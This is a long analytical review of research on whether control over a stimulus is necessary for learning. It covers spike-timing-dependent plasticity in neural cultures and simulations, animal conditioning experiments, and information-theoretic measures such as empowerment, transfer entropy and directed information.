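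The same thing happened without a specially designed layout. In random networks of 100 neurons, with ten neurons each for the signal, the target and the random stimulus, the target group's firing fell almost to the level of neurons that received no stimulus.

The networks thus learned something specific about a stimulus they could not stop. However, the group points out that, for the neurons inside the network, silencing an input neuron is equivalent to an action that removes the stimulus. How far the result counts against control as a condition for learning depends on whether the input neurons are considered part of the network or part of its environment.

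The patterns were very simple. The target always followed the signal by 10 ms, well within the 20 ms window of STDP, and a network with this rule alone could not connect a warning with a stimulus that comes a second later. The authors call the rule for inhibitory connections controversial, and they had not tested prediction in living cultures. The network also used its prediction only to cancel the response. Masumori proposes that a "proactive" agent could use the signal to act before the stimulus arrives, but leaves building one to future work.

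A network can escape a stimulus by acting against it, predicting it, or isolating it. Under what the group calls the principle of stimulus avoidance, the kind of input determines which of these the network does. It learns to act against an input it can control, learns to predict one that follows a pattern, and isolates one that is only noise. If an input is both controllable and predictable, the network may learn either to act against it or to predict it.

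Masumori and colleagues speculate that all three can arise in the same network, but their simulations used a different set-up for each. The networks that isolated inputs had an asymmetric rule and fixed inhibitory connections. Those that learned to predict had a symmetric rule for excitatory connections, and their inhibitory connections could change.

### Self and non-self

The group sees these results as the beginnings of a distinction between self and non-self. The idea comes from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, whose theory of autopoiesis describes a living thing as a system that constantly produces and repairs its own boundary. Varela illustrated this with a simulated chemistry in which a catalyst turns particles into pieces of membrane. The pieces link around the catalyst, and when the membrane decays, loose pieces fill the gaps.

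Masumori and colleagues argue that a network draws a similar boundary between inputs it can control through its body, which belong to the self, and inputs it cannot control, which are non-self. On this view, the self can extend beyond the network into the world, because a closed loop runs through the body and the surroundings. When the network isolates an uncontrollable input, the open loop breaks and the boundary becomes explicit.

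They also offer a second criterion, modelled on the immune system. A pattern counts as non-self as long as it causes strong responses and changes the network's structure. Every new input therefore starts out as non-self. It becomes part of the self once the network has learned to control or predict it and the network's structure no longer changes much.

The two criteria give different results for inputs that are predictable but not controllable. The first classifies such an input as non-self because no output affects it. The second classifies it as self once the network can cancel it. Neither criterion fits the ordinary meaning of "self" very well. Most people cannot stop their own heartbeat but count it as part of themselves, and being able to predict an eclipse does not make the moon part of an astronomer. The reading is best taken as a proposal for how to use the words "self" and "non-self",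 since the simulation results would be the same under any other description.

The comparison with a living boundary suggests testing what happens when the loop is closed after a network has isolated an input. A cell's membrane can change as conditions change, but an isolated input no longer triggers the outputs that could stop it. STDP could rebuild the connection only after the network produced the right output by chance while the stimulus was on. If that seldom happened, the network would continue not to respond to a stimulus it could now stop, a little like the yoked dogs in the shuttle box, though for a different reason.

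### Closed to information

Informational closure, which Masumori and Ikegami found in networks that avoid stimuli, describes the effect of stimulus avoidance in terms that do not involve a self. The concept comes from Nils Bertschinger. With N for the state of the network and W for the state of its surroundings, the flow of information into the network in one step is

I(N_{t+1}; W_t | N_t) = H(N_{t+1} | N_t) − H(N_{t+1} | N_t, W_t)

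The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the network's next state without knowledge of the surroundings, and the second is the uncertainty with that knowledge. If they are equal, the flow is zero and the network is closed.

Suppose that a coin toss decides at each step whether a pulse arrives, and that a neuron fires exactly when a pulse has just arrived. The neuron's present state doesn't help predict its next state, which the surroundings determine completely, so the flow is one bit. The flow drops to zero if the network cuts the connection from the sensor to this neuron. It is also zero, with the connection intact, if a pulse arrives at every second step, because the neuron's present state is then enough to predict its next one.

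Isolation, prediction, and action that keeps the pulses from arriving can therefore all lead to closure. An entry in KAKEN, Japan's database of publicly funded research, lists a 2022 conference talk on closure by Masumori and Ikegami, along with plans to extend the work to models of single cells and swarms and compare these with the behaviour of the pond organism *Tetrahymena* and of honeybees.

Closure alone doesn't show that a network has learned anything. The simulated networks with too much weakening lost nearly all the connections from their input neurons and could not learn, but very little information would have flowed into them, as in a closed network. Closure also doesn't measure how much control an agent has, because it concerns the flow of information from the world to the network, while empowerment concerns the flow from actions to later sensor readings. A robot that has learned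 to avoid walls may take in almost no information and still control the pulses. A robot that has isolated pulses it could never stop takes in just as little, but its empowerment is zero, as it was before.

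## Controllability stated as a condition for learning (2019)

By 2019 the Tokyo group had described networks that act to stop a stimulus, networks that predict one, and networks that isolate one. In *Reactive, Proactive, and Inductive Agents*, Sinapayen and colleagues asked what a network and its surroundings need before such learning can happen, and controllability is part of their answer. The article draws on the group's earlier experiments and adds no new ones. They circulated a preprint in 2019 and published the article in January 2020 as a "Hypothesis and Theory" article.

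### Three kinds of agent

A reactive agent, such as the robot that learns to turn at the wall, learns during its lifetime how to react to stimuli. It cannot start to turn until the pulses have begun, so if the stimulus is harmful, the agent always suffers some damage. A proactive agent acts on a prediction, so it could turn at a warning flash. An inductive agent also generalises, so it can respond to a new stimulus that resembles old ones.

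The scheme adapts one by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In Dennett's scheme, Darwinian creatures have fixed reactions, Skinnerian creatures learn by trial and error, Popperian creatures try out actions in their heads, and Gregorian creatures use what their predecessors found out. Reactive agents correspond to the Skinnerian class and proactive agents to the Popperian class. Inductive agents fall between the Popperian and Gregorian classes.

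Sinapayen and colleagues propose that evolution produced the three kinds in this order. Larger networks of excitatory neurons can learn more reactions, but they also burst more, so evolution favours inhibitory neurons that reduce the bursting. Some of these inhibitory neurons then learn by accident to predict stimuli, and agents that happen to use the predictions do better. Finally, if changing connections is penalised, networks group similar inputs, because one prediction can then apply to many inputs.

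The evidence weakens at each step. The group had seen reactive learning in cultures and simulations, but prediction only in simulations. They describe their section on proactive behaviour as "purely speculative", and nobody had built an inductive agent of this kind. Controllability belongs to the first step, reactive learning.

### Three conditions for learning to react

The first condition, Connectivity, is that information from the sensors can reach the actuators. The second, Controllability, is that some of the agent's outputs can "modify the source of the input in the environment". The third is that the loop from the stimulus to the output and back to the stimulus closes soon enough for the network to connect the action with its result.

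For the Controllability condition, Sinapayen and colleagues cite the comparison between closed and open loops in cultures and simulations. Masumori had added to this comparison an estimate of how many connections led from input to output neurons, based on how well one neuron's spikes helped to predict another's. The estimate rose in the closed loop but not in the open one.

The evidence for Connectivity comes from the five runs with a real robot, where networks with more fast connections from input to output improved more. Five runs give only a very imprecise estimate of the strength of this relation. With a correlation of 0.88, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.99. Sinapayen and colleagues add that a network with no suitable connections cannot learn the behaviour, which is surely true but hardly needs experimental support.

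Noise can also break Connectivity by drowning out the signal on its way through the network. This is why they state that a network of 60,000 neurons cannot learn even simple behaviour. The figure is an estimate, because nobody had simulated a network of that size, and Masumori's largest had 3,000 neurons. Masumori first simulated chains of neurons and fed noise into them. Chains with at least ten neurons between input and output could learn if the average connection was at least 0.4 times as strong as the noise. Masumori then generated random networks of different sizes, without simulating any spikes, and compared the connections on paths from input to output with the other connections leading into those paths. The ratio of the first to the second fell as the networks grew, reaching 0.4 at 50,000 to 60,000 neurons.

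The first ratio compares the strength of a connection with the strength of noise, while the second compares numbers of connections, and a connection from a neuron that seldom fires adds little noise. The real limit could therefore be well above or below 60,000. Masumori asked for proper simulations and treated the estimate as encouraging, because it is above the 10,000 to 50,000 neurons in Shahaf and Marom's cultures. The 2019 article presents the estimate as something the group had already shown.

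### How long the loop may take

Sinapayen and colleagues call the time limit τ. They put it at 20 ms for two neurons with STDP and no other memory, and at 40 ms for simulated networks of 100 neurons. Masumori's thesis describes the 40 ms figure as preliminary.

Neither number is a sharp boundary, because under the group's STDP rule the benefit of control fades gradually with delay. In the earlier example, a stimulus makes an input neuron fire every 10 ms, and the output neuron fires 3 ms after one of these spikes. Each later input spike weakens the connection a little, and stopping the stimulus at once prevents all of this weakening. If the stimulus takes 20 ms to stop, two more input spikes arrive first, but stopping it still prevents 36% of the weakening. A delay of 40 ms reduces this to 13%, and a delay of 100 ms to less than 1%. How much of this benefit a network needs presumably depends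 on how noisy it is.

The cultures do not fit the limits well. In Masumori's experiments with the virtual robot, the output neurons had to fire 20 to 40 ms after a pulse, which is too late for the first limit but not for the second. Shahaf and Marom required a response after 40 to 60 ms, which is too late for both. Sinapayen and colleagues could reply that τ depends on a network's memory, and that a culture may have a longer memory than a simulation. But if the only way to find a culture's τ is to see what it can learn, no result could count against the condition.

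A humanoid robot called Alter raises a similar difficulty. In 2016 the group connected it to a simulated network of 1,000 neurons at a museum in Tokyo. When visitors came close, distance sensors stimulated the network, and if Alter raised a hand, the stimulation stopped for 1.65 seconds. The success rate rose to nearly 70% within about 1,000 seconds. But the robot's joints sent their positions only every 50 ms, and compressed air moved its arms, so the loop probably took longer than 40 ms, unless the simulation ran slower than real time. Masumori did not run an open-loop version for comparison, so the network may have raised the hands more often only because it had become more active.

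In animals the gap is much wider. Sinapayen and colleagues mention the fruit fly, whose neural connections respond to timing differences of a few milliseconds while its behaviour takes seconds. They take a possible solution from Patrick Drew and Larry Abbott, who proposed in 2006 that neurons keep firing for some time after a stimulus. A result that arrives seconds later can then fall within milliseconds of a spike that the stimulus caused.

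### A closing list without Controllability

At the end of the article, Sinapayen and colleagues list four conditions that their evolutionary steps require: Connectivity, Predictability and two time conditions. Predictability means that one stimulus reliably follows another after a fixed interval. Controllability is not on the list, although the next paragraph calls it a "preliminary" condition for the reactive agent. That status cannot explain the omission, because the same paragraph gives it to Connectivity and the first time condition, which are both on the list.

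A change of terms may explain this. In the thesis, Masumori used "Controllability" for two things. For learning to act, it meant that some output can stop the stimulus, and that the stimulus stops within τ of that output. For learning to predict, it meant that the warning and the target stimulus are no more than τ apart, which has nothing to do with control. The article restates this second meaning as a time condition and no longer uses the word when discussing prediction. The closing list also describes the second time condition differently from the section that introduces it. This looks more like careless editing than a change of mind. The preprint by Sinapayen and colleagues has the same list, so the problem was not corrected during ten months of review.

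### One bit or less

Sinapayen and colleagues call Controllability a special case of control as Klyubin and colleagues define it. The simplest way to test this claim is to reduce the agent to one choice and one result. The output neuron either fires or does not, and the stimulus is then either on or off. This is a legitimate use of the measure, since Klyubin and colleagues let the sensor in their model represent a subset of an agent's sensors. The agent's control over the stimulus is the capacity of the channel from the neuron's firing to the stimulus.

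| Stimulus off after firing | Stimulus off after not firing | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 bit |
| 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| 60% | 40% | 0.03 bits |
| 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| 90% | 0% | 0.76 bits |
| 60% | 0% | 0.41 bits |

The first four rows assume that the stimulus stops without the output as often as it fails to stop with it. An output that is "60% reliable" therefore gives hardly any control, because the stimulus also stops 40% of the time without it. An observer would need nearly a hundred trials with the output and as many without it to have a good chance of noticing the difference. In the last two rows, the stimulus never stops by itself. An output that works 60% of the time then gives more than ten times as much control as in the first case, because the stimulus stops only when the agent stops it.

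An output either can affect the stimulus or cannot, so controllability corresponds to a capacity above zero. Every row except the fourth meets this condition. In this sense, controllability is a special case of Klyubin's control, limited to a single input and to whether there is any control.

STDP does not measure this capacity. In the example with a spike every 10 ms, the connection gains 0.086 when the output neuron fires and loses 0.070 if another input spike follows. If the stimulus stops 60% of the time after the output neuron fires, the connection gains 0.058 on average. It gains the same amount if the stimulus stops 60% of the time whatever the neuron does. The rule depends on what follows an output spike, whereas capacity also depends on what would have happened without that spike. A network can come to favour the right output only because, over many trials, other neurons are less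 likely to have fired just before the stimulus stopped.

Sinapayen and colleagues also relate empowerment to their evolutionary order. They argue that a reactive agent has little control over its future and has to predict the results of its actions to gain more. This does not follow from the definition, because empowerment depends on what the agent's actions would do, whether or not the agent knows it. If turning early always prevents the pulses, a robot that has not yet learned what the warning flash means has as much empowerment as one that has, although the second robot makes better use of it. A signal does increase empowerment if the agent can tell from it which action will work, for example which of two levers is connected. The signal is then a context in the sense of Klyubin and colleagues' 2008 paper.

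### Turning off the lamp or shutting one's eyes

Taken literally, the phrase about modifying the source means that Controllability is not a special case of Klyubin's control, because an agent can meet the condition and have no control in Klyubin's sense. For example, a robot that can spray paint on the wall can modify the source of its pulses. But if it measures distance by sound, the paint doesn't change its readings, so its empowerment over them is zero.

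Someone facing a bright lamp can switch it off or shut their eyes. Only switching it off changes the lamp, but both actions change the light that the person senses from on to off. Klyubin and colleagues measure control only by what the agent perceives, and they treat the body as part of the channel between action and sensor, so the eyelid and the light switch each give one bit of control.

The experiments by Sinapayen and colleagues meet the condition only if "modify the source" includes changing the agent's relation to the source. Turning away from a wall does not modify the wall, and when Alter raised its hand, the visitors in Tokyo stayed where they were and a program stopped stimulating the network. On this broader reading, it is hard to see why shutting one's eyes would not count, though it might seem that the group wanted to exclude such cases.

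A network that learns through STDP grows the same connections whether an action shuts the eyes or removes the light, because its input neurons fall silent at the same moment in both cases. This learning depends on whether an output can change the spikes of the network's own input neurons. The difference matters a great deal to the animal, however, if the light comes from a fire. Shutting its eyes also hides the results of many other actions, though switching off the only lamp in a room does that too.

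### Control that a network cannot use

In the thesis, Masumori argues that the conditions are sufficient as well as necessary, so a network with plasticity such as STDP will learn to avoid the stimulus if it meets them. Control alone is not enough. Suppose a pedestrian presses a button at a crossing and the light changes half a minute later. Over a long enough horizon, the pedestrian has control over the light, and a person easily learns what the button does. A network with STDP and no other memory would not learn this, because by the time the light changed, the spikes that pressed the button would no longer influence any connection. The group therefore also needs a time condition.

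An output can also change a stimulus without stopping it. If it halved the strength of each pulse, a sensor that registers strength would give the agent one bit of control. But if the weaker pulses still made the input neuron fire at the same moments, the network would not learn from the change, because STDP depends only on the timing of spikes. An output that slowed the pulses down would change that timing. If the next input spike came 17 ms after the output spike instead of 7 ms, the connection would lose 0.042 instead of 0.070, and its net gain would rise from 0.016 to 0.044.

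Some agents can start a stimulus but not stop it, like a child who can wake a baby but cannot get it back to sleep. Sinapayen and colleagues count this as Controllability in their main text, and say that the network will learn to avoid the output that starts the stimulus. Their caption to the diagram of the conditions gives a narrower definition, which requires an output that can inhibit the stimulation. The narrower definition fits better with learning to react, because an agent that can only start a stimulus has no reaction to learn once the stimulus is on.

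Finally, the effect of an output may depend on something the agent cannot sense. Suppose firing turns the stimulus off and not firing leaves it on, but an unseen context reverses these effects half the time. The capacity is then zero, as it was for the button that toggles a lamp in an unknown state. If the reversal occurs one time in ten, the capacity is 0.53 bits, the same as if the output were 90% reliable, because the agent cannot distinguish an unseen context from noise.

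Controllability still holds throughout, because the agent can always do something that would change the stimulus. Here the measured capacity is a better guide than Controllability to what a network can learn. STDP would strengthen the connection in one situation and weaken it in the other, as may have happened to the simulated robots in the corners of their arena.

### In what sense control is necessary

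After describing the comparison between closed and open loops, Sinapayen and colleagues conclude that Controllability is "necessary for proper learning". Part of this claim follows from logic alone, so no experiment on cultures or simulations could have contradicted it. If no output affects a stimulus, no output can stop it, so a learner cannot learn to stop it. A robot in an open loop might come to turn at every pulse, and might even do so just before the pulses end, but it would not have learned to end them.

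The same is nearly true of the other two conditions. If nothing from the sensors reaches the actuators, the agent's actions cannot depend on what it senses. And if τ is defined as the time within which a network can evaluate its actions, the network cannot learn from results that come later. Experiments can supply the numbers, such as how fast the loop has to be and how much noise a network can tolerate.

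Many systems, such as thermostats, can affect an input without ever getting better at controlling it. Whether networks learn once they have control is therefore an empirical question. The group's simulated networks and small cultures usually learned the simple tasks, although three of the five runs with a real robot failed. These results are the more valuable part of the evidence because they show that a rule applied separately to each connection can be enough for learning.

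What networks do without control is also an empirical question. Sinapayen and colleagues write that such networks "did not learn to react to the input". This is a fair summary for the cultures, whose output neurons did not fire more in the required window at the end of the open-loop runs. The simulations by Masumori and colleagues are less clear, because without control the connections from the input neurons shrank under asymmetric STDP but grew under symmetric STDP, the version described in the 2019 article. A network with the symmetric rule might well respond more strongly to a stimulus it cannot stop. What happens without control therefore depends on the learning rule, so a general claim about it cannot rest on a definition.

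The comparison also removes control in only one way, by stopping the stimulus at random. A stimulus can also be perfectly regular when the agent cannot affect it, and the comparison doesn't cover that case.

### Pavlov's dogs

Sinapayen and colleagues require Predictability, but not Controllability, for prediction. They set out the conditions under which a network can learn to predict a stimulus "without any actions". Simulations by Masumori and colleagues support these conditions, since the networks learned to cancel a stimulus they could not prevent. However, one sentence in the closing discussion calls Predictability and the second time condition "additional" to those for reacting. Taken strictly, this would mean that an agent needs control in order to predict, which the group's own simulations contradict.

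A much older example, from animals, shows that learning in general does not require control over the stimulus. In Ivan Pavlov's experiments, a dog heard a metronome shortly before it got food, and after a number of repetitions it salivated at the sound alone. The dog could not stop the metronome, and the food came whether or not the dog salivated. Psychologists call this Pavlovian or classical conditioning, and they distinguish it from instrumental conditioning, in which the outcome depends on what the animal does.

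The example is also a problem for the narrower claim about reacting. Sinapayen and colleagues define reactive agents as ones that learn how to react to stimuli in their environment, and salivating at a metronome is a learned reaction to a stimulus. They could answer that the dog is a proactive agent because it responds to a prediction of food. That seems fair, but then the claim about Controllability must be limited to learning reactions that change the stimulus, rather than learned reactions in general.

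The dog may have had some control, because saliva makes dry food easier to swallow, and salivating early may have been rewarded by a better meal. Fred Sheffield tested this in the 1960s by withholding the food whenever a dog salivated at the signal. The dogs kept salivating on many trials, even though they lost food by doing so. David and Harriet Williams found the same in pigeons in 1969. Their birds pecked at a lit key that came on before grain, and many went on pecking even though every peck cancelled the grain. These animals had control over the food but learned to respond when not responding would have got them fed, so the reward for responding cannot explain why they responded.

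Richard Solomon and Lucille Turner tested learning in dogs that could not move at all. They first taught the dogs to press a panel at a visual signal to avoid a shock. They then paralysed the dogs with curare and played two tones, one followed by shock and the other not. After the dogs recovered, the tone that had been followed by shock made them press the panel much more than the other tone did. They had learned what the tone meant while they were paralysed and could do nothing about either the tone or the shock.

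Conditioning does seem to need one stimulus to carry information about another. In 1968 Robert Rescorla gave rats shocks during a tone and varied how often shocks also came without it. When shocks were just as likely without the tone as with it, the rats showed little or no fear of the tone, despite many pairings. This resembles the case of the open-loop robot, whose pulses are as likely to stop after a turn as after no turn, except that the rats lacked a relation between two stimuli rather than between an action and a stimulus.

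The Tokyo group's networks are not good models of these animals. Pavlov's signals often came several seconds before the food, but in preliminary results reported by Sinapayen and colleagues, the networks failed to predict the target when the interval was too long. The conditioning experiments count against the broad claim about learning but do not test STDP.

The agent needs control again when it has to do something useful with its prediction. The article's example of proactive behaviour is an agent that learns to move at a warning to avoid damage. It lists Predictability, Connectivity and the two time limits as conditions for such behaviour, but not Controllability. However, a dog that hears a tone before a shock it cannot avoid can learn only to be afraid. To learn to jump clear in time, it needs both a tone that predicts the shock and a barrier it can jump.

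## Formal accounts that separate control, prediction and learning (2008–2026)

A dog can learn that a shock follows a tone without being able to control either. Psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists have proposed definitions that precisely distinguish predicting an input from controlling it, and some of these definitions also distinguish both from learning.

### Two probabilities

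Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, restate the definition of control that grew out of the experiments on dogs. An animal can control an outcome if there is some act for which

P(outcome | act) ≠ P(outcome | no act)

Psychologists call such a difference a contingency. The animal has no control if the two probabilities are equal for everything it can do, as they were for the yoked dogs in the harness.

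The size of the difference roughly measures how much control the agent has, but it doesn't always agree with channel capacity. Suppose a stimulus stops 60% of the time after an output and 40% of the time without it. The difference is 20 percentage points and the capacity is 0.03 bits. If the stimulus stops 20% of the time after the output and never without it, the difference is still 20 points, but the capacity is 0.11 bits, nearly four times as much. In the second case, anyone who sees the stimulus stop can be certain that the agent produced the output. Both measures are zero when there is no control.

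Behaviourists in the 1960s thought that animals learned from contiguity, which means that an outcome soon after a response strengthens the response. Contiguity involves only the probability of the outcome given the response, not its probability without the response. An animal that learned this way could not distinguish an act that causes an outcome from one that merely coincides with it. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) has the same limitation.

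Baratta and colleagues use this distinction to argue that the dorsal raphe nucleus cannot detect control by itself. In a rat, it has only about 30,000 neurons, and it lacks the inputs about touch and movement needed to compare the two probabilities. They conclude that the cortex makes the comparison. The number of neurons alone can't settle this, since the cultures in Haifa had about as many. But those cultures, if they did learn to stop their pulses, could have done so without detecting a contingency.

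### Control as an expectation

A contingency is a fact about the world that an animal in a new place doesn't yet know. *Psychiatry* (Huys, Vogelstein and Dayan, 2008) treated control as a prior belief, which a learner holds before it has any evidence. Huys and Dayan gave a fuller account in *A Bayesian formulation of behavioral control* (2009).

In the 2008 version, a learner expects a lot of control if it expects each action to keep having the same result. After choosing action a N(a) times and getting reward r on N(r,a) of them, it expects r next time with probability

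P(r | a) = [α B(r) + N(r,a)] / [α + N(a)]

Here B(r) is the initial guess, which gives every reward the same chance, and α sets how much weight the learner gives that guess. If α is close to zero, the learner expects an action to repeat whatever it did before. If α is very large, experience hardly changes the guess. Huys and colleagues use −log α to measure expected control.

They illustrate the effect with a slot machine that pays between 1 and 5 points. In five pulls it has paid 2 points twice and 4 points three times, an average of 3.2. An untried machine next to it has an expected payment of 3. With one pull left, the familiar machine is the better choice.

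With two pulls left, the choice depends on α. A learner with α near zero expects 6.4 points from pulling the familiar machine twice. If it tries the new machine first, it expects 3 points from that pull. It can then stay if the new machine gives 4 or 5 points and otherwise go back, so it expects 3.72 points from the second pull and 6.72 in total. A learner with a very large α expects about 3 points from every pull of either machine, so it expects no gain from trying the new one.

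Someone who expects no control therefore has less reason to explore, and without exploring may never discover the control they have. Unlike the connection between control and learning in the 2019 condition, this one depends on what the learner expects, so it can hold back learning even when the learner has full control, as in the shuttle box.

Huys and colleagues tested the model on 17 healthy people and 15 with major depression, who chose between slot machines in 100 imaginary casino rooms. The model assigned an average probability of 0.54 to the choices people made, compared with 0.48 for a simpler rule that did not look ahead and 0.37 for chance. The machines were erratic in the first 50 rooms and mostly reliable after that. Hopelessness questionnaire scores were related to the expectation of control mainly in the reliable rooms. The groups were small and the depressed group was older,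 though the analysis adjusted for age. *A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour* reports that a related belief, about how likely an action is to prevent a bad outcome, was fairly stable across two tasks and two occasions.

Huys and colleagues acknowledge that expecting repeatable results is not quite the same as expecting control. If all actions always led to the same single outcome, the results would be perfectly repeatable, but the agent would have very little control. Nor would they say an agent had much control if it could bring about every outcome except the one it cared about. They kept the simpler definition because it made the mathematics easier.

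### What an action adds to a prediction

To separate control from predictability, one can ask how much knowing the action improves a prediction that already uses everything else. Ligneul, Mainen and colleagues (2022), in *Stress-sensitive inference of task controllability*, measure control in this way, using a quantity called transfer entropy:

TE = H(S′|S) − H(S′|S,A)

S is the present state, A is the action and S′ is the next state. The first term is the uncertainty about the next state given only the present state, and the second is the uncertainty given both the present state and the action.

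Suppose a robot's warning light flashes at random half the time, and the robot turns half the time regardless of the light. The table gives the chance of pulses at the next step under four rules. The last two columns give the information that the light and the action together provide about the pulses, and the part of it that the action adds.

| What decides the pulses | Flash, turn | Flash, go on | No flash, turn | No flash, go on | Light and action together | Added by the action |
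|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The light | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| The action | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The action, usually | 10% | 90% | 10% | 90% | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Neither | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 bits | 0 bits |

When the light determines the pulses, a robot that has seen the light can predict them fully but has no control over them. Knowing its own action doesn't improve the prediction. When the robot's action determines the pulses, they are just as predictable, but only if the robot takes that action into account.

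In general, the information from the state and action together is the sum of two parts:

I(S′;S,A) = I(S′;S) + I(S′;A|S)

The last term is the transfer entropy. Neither part can be negative, so an agent's control over an input is never greater than the input's predictability. If an agent is controlling an input, the input is at least partly predictable to anyone who knows what the agent is doing. The converse is false, as the case of the light shows.

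Ligneul and colleagues built an experiment around this contrast. Participants saw a square, a circle or a triangle and chose one of three colours, and then another shape appeared. No shape earned a reward. The next shape usually depended on the colour under two hidden rules, and on the previous shape, regardless of colour, under two others. The rules changed without warning. Occasionally, participants had to predict what would follow a given shape and colour, and then what would follow the same shape with a different colour. People who think they have control should give two different answers.

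In three experiments, with 50, 32 and 54 people, participants predicted the next shape better than chance under both kinds of rule. They could therefore learn how the shapes followed one another even when they could not influence the shapes. The participants knew there were rules to find, so the experiments provide little evidence on whether people learn such rules unprompted.

The researchers propose that people judge their control using two models in the brain. An "actor" model predicts the next shape from the present shape and the colour, and a "spectator" model predicts it from the shape alone. The estimate of control goes up whenever the actor model assigns a higher probability to what happens than the spectator model does. In 72.1% of cases, this scheme correctly predicted whether participants would treat the task as controllable, compared with 66.5% for the actor model alone.

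The improvement is modest, and participants had an additional clue. Only one of the four rules, a controllable one, allowed the same shape to appear twice in a row. In the first experiment, participants' answers indicated control 82% of the time under this rule and 76% under the other controllable rule. Participants seem to have used repetition as a sign of control, and the researchers adjusted their models for this.

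An actor model can also learn both controllable and uncontrollable rules without estimating control, if the rules stay the same for long enough. According to Ligneul and colleagues, estimating control makes learning more efficient when the two kinds of rule alternate quickly. On this account, knowing whether one has control helps learning but isn't required for it.

Transfer entropy, like mutual information but unlike channel capacity, depends on how the agent chooses its actions. It is zero if the agent always does the same thing in a given state, so the measure works only if the agent sometimes varies its actions.

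Many experiments on control do not separate it from predictability, a problem that *Sense of control buffers against stress* also notes. A recent example is *Causal inference and learned helplessness*, in which Hew and Bramley asked 93 people to keep one variable within a target range by moving two others that might affect it. During training, some participants had poor control because the links between the variables varied randomly in strength and there was far more noise. Everyone had good control in the test that followed, but participants who had poor control in training intervened less often. Widening the target range, which made scoring easier, did not significantly affect how often people intervened.

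Hew and Bramley attribute the difference to control. The extra noise also made the variables harder to predict for someone only watching, so the training differed in both control and predictability. A comparison group could have watched equally noisy variables with reliable links. In the test, participants with a small target range identified a causal link more often than chance, though only narrowly after the poor training. The poor training may have reduced their willingness to act more than their ability to learn what caused what.

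### Finding out how much control one has

Most early work on empowerment assumed that the programmer knew the probability of each sensor reading after each sequence of actions. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, had the agent learn these probabilities instead.

Their agent records each state, the action it took and the state that followed. It fits a statistical model to these records using Gaussian process regression, which estimates values between the recorded points and how uncertain each estimate is. The agent applies the model repeatedly to forecast the results of several actions in a row, and random samples from the forecasts give an approximate channel capacity. The agent can then choose the action that leads to the state with the highest empowerment, and taking that action also adds to its records.

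Jung and colleagues first illustrate empowerment with a simulated taxi on a grid of 25 squares, with known probabilities. Over three steps, empowerment ranges from the equivalent of about 5 to about 16 distinguishable results. It is low in the corners and higher in the middle, and it rises near a waiting passenger because the taxi can do something there that it can't do elsewhere.

In a noise-free system with continuous states, such as the exact angle of a pole, two slightly different pushes always lead to slightly different angles. Every action then has its own result, so empowerment is at its maximum everywhere. The researchers therefore add a little noise to such systems, which limits how finely the agent can tell results apart. The empowerment they calculate depends partly on this added noise.

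An agent that estimates its control from experience can also overestimate it. Suppose the open-loop robot turns ten times and goes on ten times, and the pulses stop half the time on average after either action. The two counts of stops will usually differ a little by chance. If the robot calculates its control directly from the observed frequencies, its estimate will average about 0.04 bits, although it has no control. That is more than the true capacity of an output that stops a stimulus 60% of the time when the stimulus stops 40% of the time without it.

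An agent must therefore learn something before it can measure its control. This doesn't conflict with the 2019 condition, which requires that some output be able to affect the source of the input, whether or not the network has learned that it can. If the network had to learn this first, the condition would be circular, since it would require learning before any learning could happen.

The agent's learned model also predicts what follows each action, and the agent can learn these predictions even for inputs it cannot control. With enough trials, the open-loop robot would find that the pulses are equally likely to stop whatever it does, and so learn from the pulses themselves that it cannot control them. It could then stop wasting turns on them.

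### The flow from observations to actions

In 2025, Abel and colleagues proposed a measure of influence in the opposite direction, from what an agent senses to what it does. They call it plasticity. The word refers only to behaviour here, whereas in neuroscience it usually refers to changes in the connections between neurons, as in STDP.

Both directions use directed information, which the information theorist James Massey introduced in 1990. For two sequences, X₁ to Xₙ and Y₁ to Yₙ, it is

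I(X → Y) = Σ I(X₁, …, X_i; Y_i | Y₁, …, Y_{i−1})

with the sum running from i = 1 to n. Each term is the amount that the X's so far reveal about the next Y, beyond what the earlier Y's had already revealed. Mutual information is the same in both directions, but directed information generally is not.

The agent acts first in this framework, so the order of events is A₁, O₁, A₂, O₂ and so on, where O is an observation. Empowerment is the flow I(A → O). Plasticity is the flow I(O → A), in which each action can depend only on observations that came before it:

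I(O → A) = Σ I(O₁, …, O_{i−1}; A_i | A₁, …, A_{i−1})

with the sum running from i = 2 to n. In the full definitions, empowerment is the largest flow that any agent in a chosen set could achieve in a given environment, and plasticity is the largest flow that any environment in a chosen set could produce in a given agent. Abel and colleagues also extend both measures to any stretch of an agent's life. If the agents fix all their actions in advance, empowerment becomes Klyubin and colleagues' measure, but with the whole series of readings in place of the last one.

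In this framework, an agent is a rule that maps the history so far to the next action, and an environment is a rule that maps it to the next observation. The definitions are symmetric, so the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. In a poker game between Alice and Bob, for example, each player is the other's environment. If Alice has more chips, she can make more kinds of bet, so she is more empowered and Bob's play can depend on hers in more ways.

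The open-loop robot can have plasticity without empowerment. Suppose it goes on at the first step, and a coin toss decides whether it then senses pulses or quiet. At the second step, it turns if it sensed pulses and goes on if it sensed quiet. Another coin toss decides the final reading. Its plasticity is

I(O₁;A₂|A₁) = H(A₂|A₁) − H(A₂|A₁,O₁) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

because the second action is a fair coin toss to someone who hasn't seen the reading, and certain to someone who has. Its empowerment is

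I(A₁;O₁) + I(A₁,A₂;O₂|O₁) = 0 + 0 = 0 bits

because neither action affects either reading. No other way of acting would raise it. An input can therefore affect an agent's behaviour even if the agent has no control over the input.

### How the two flows compete

Abel and colleagues also prove that an agent cannot maximize both at once. Over the same interval, the two flows add up to the mutual information between the actions and the observations, given what happened earlier. This total can't exceed the variety of the actions or of the observations, whichever is smaller. With two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, the limit is one bit per step.

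The paper's formula sets the limit one step too low because it calculates the number of steps as the last minus the first. For a single step, this would give a limit of zero, although one action that fully determines one reading carries a bit. The mistake does not affect the argument that the flows compete.

Suppose the robot's second action now works, so turning always brings quiet and going on always brings pulses. A coin toss still decides the first reading. The table illustrates the competition by comparing three robots that differ only in how their second action depends on what they sensed.

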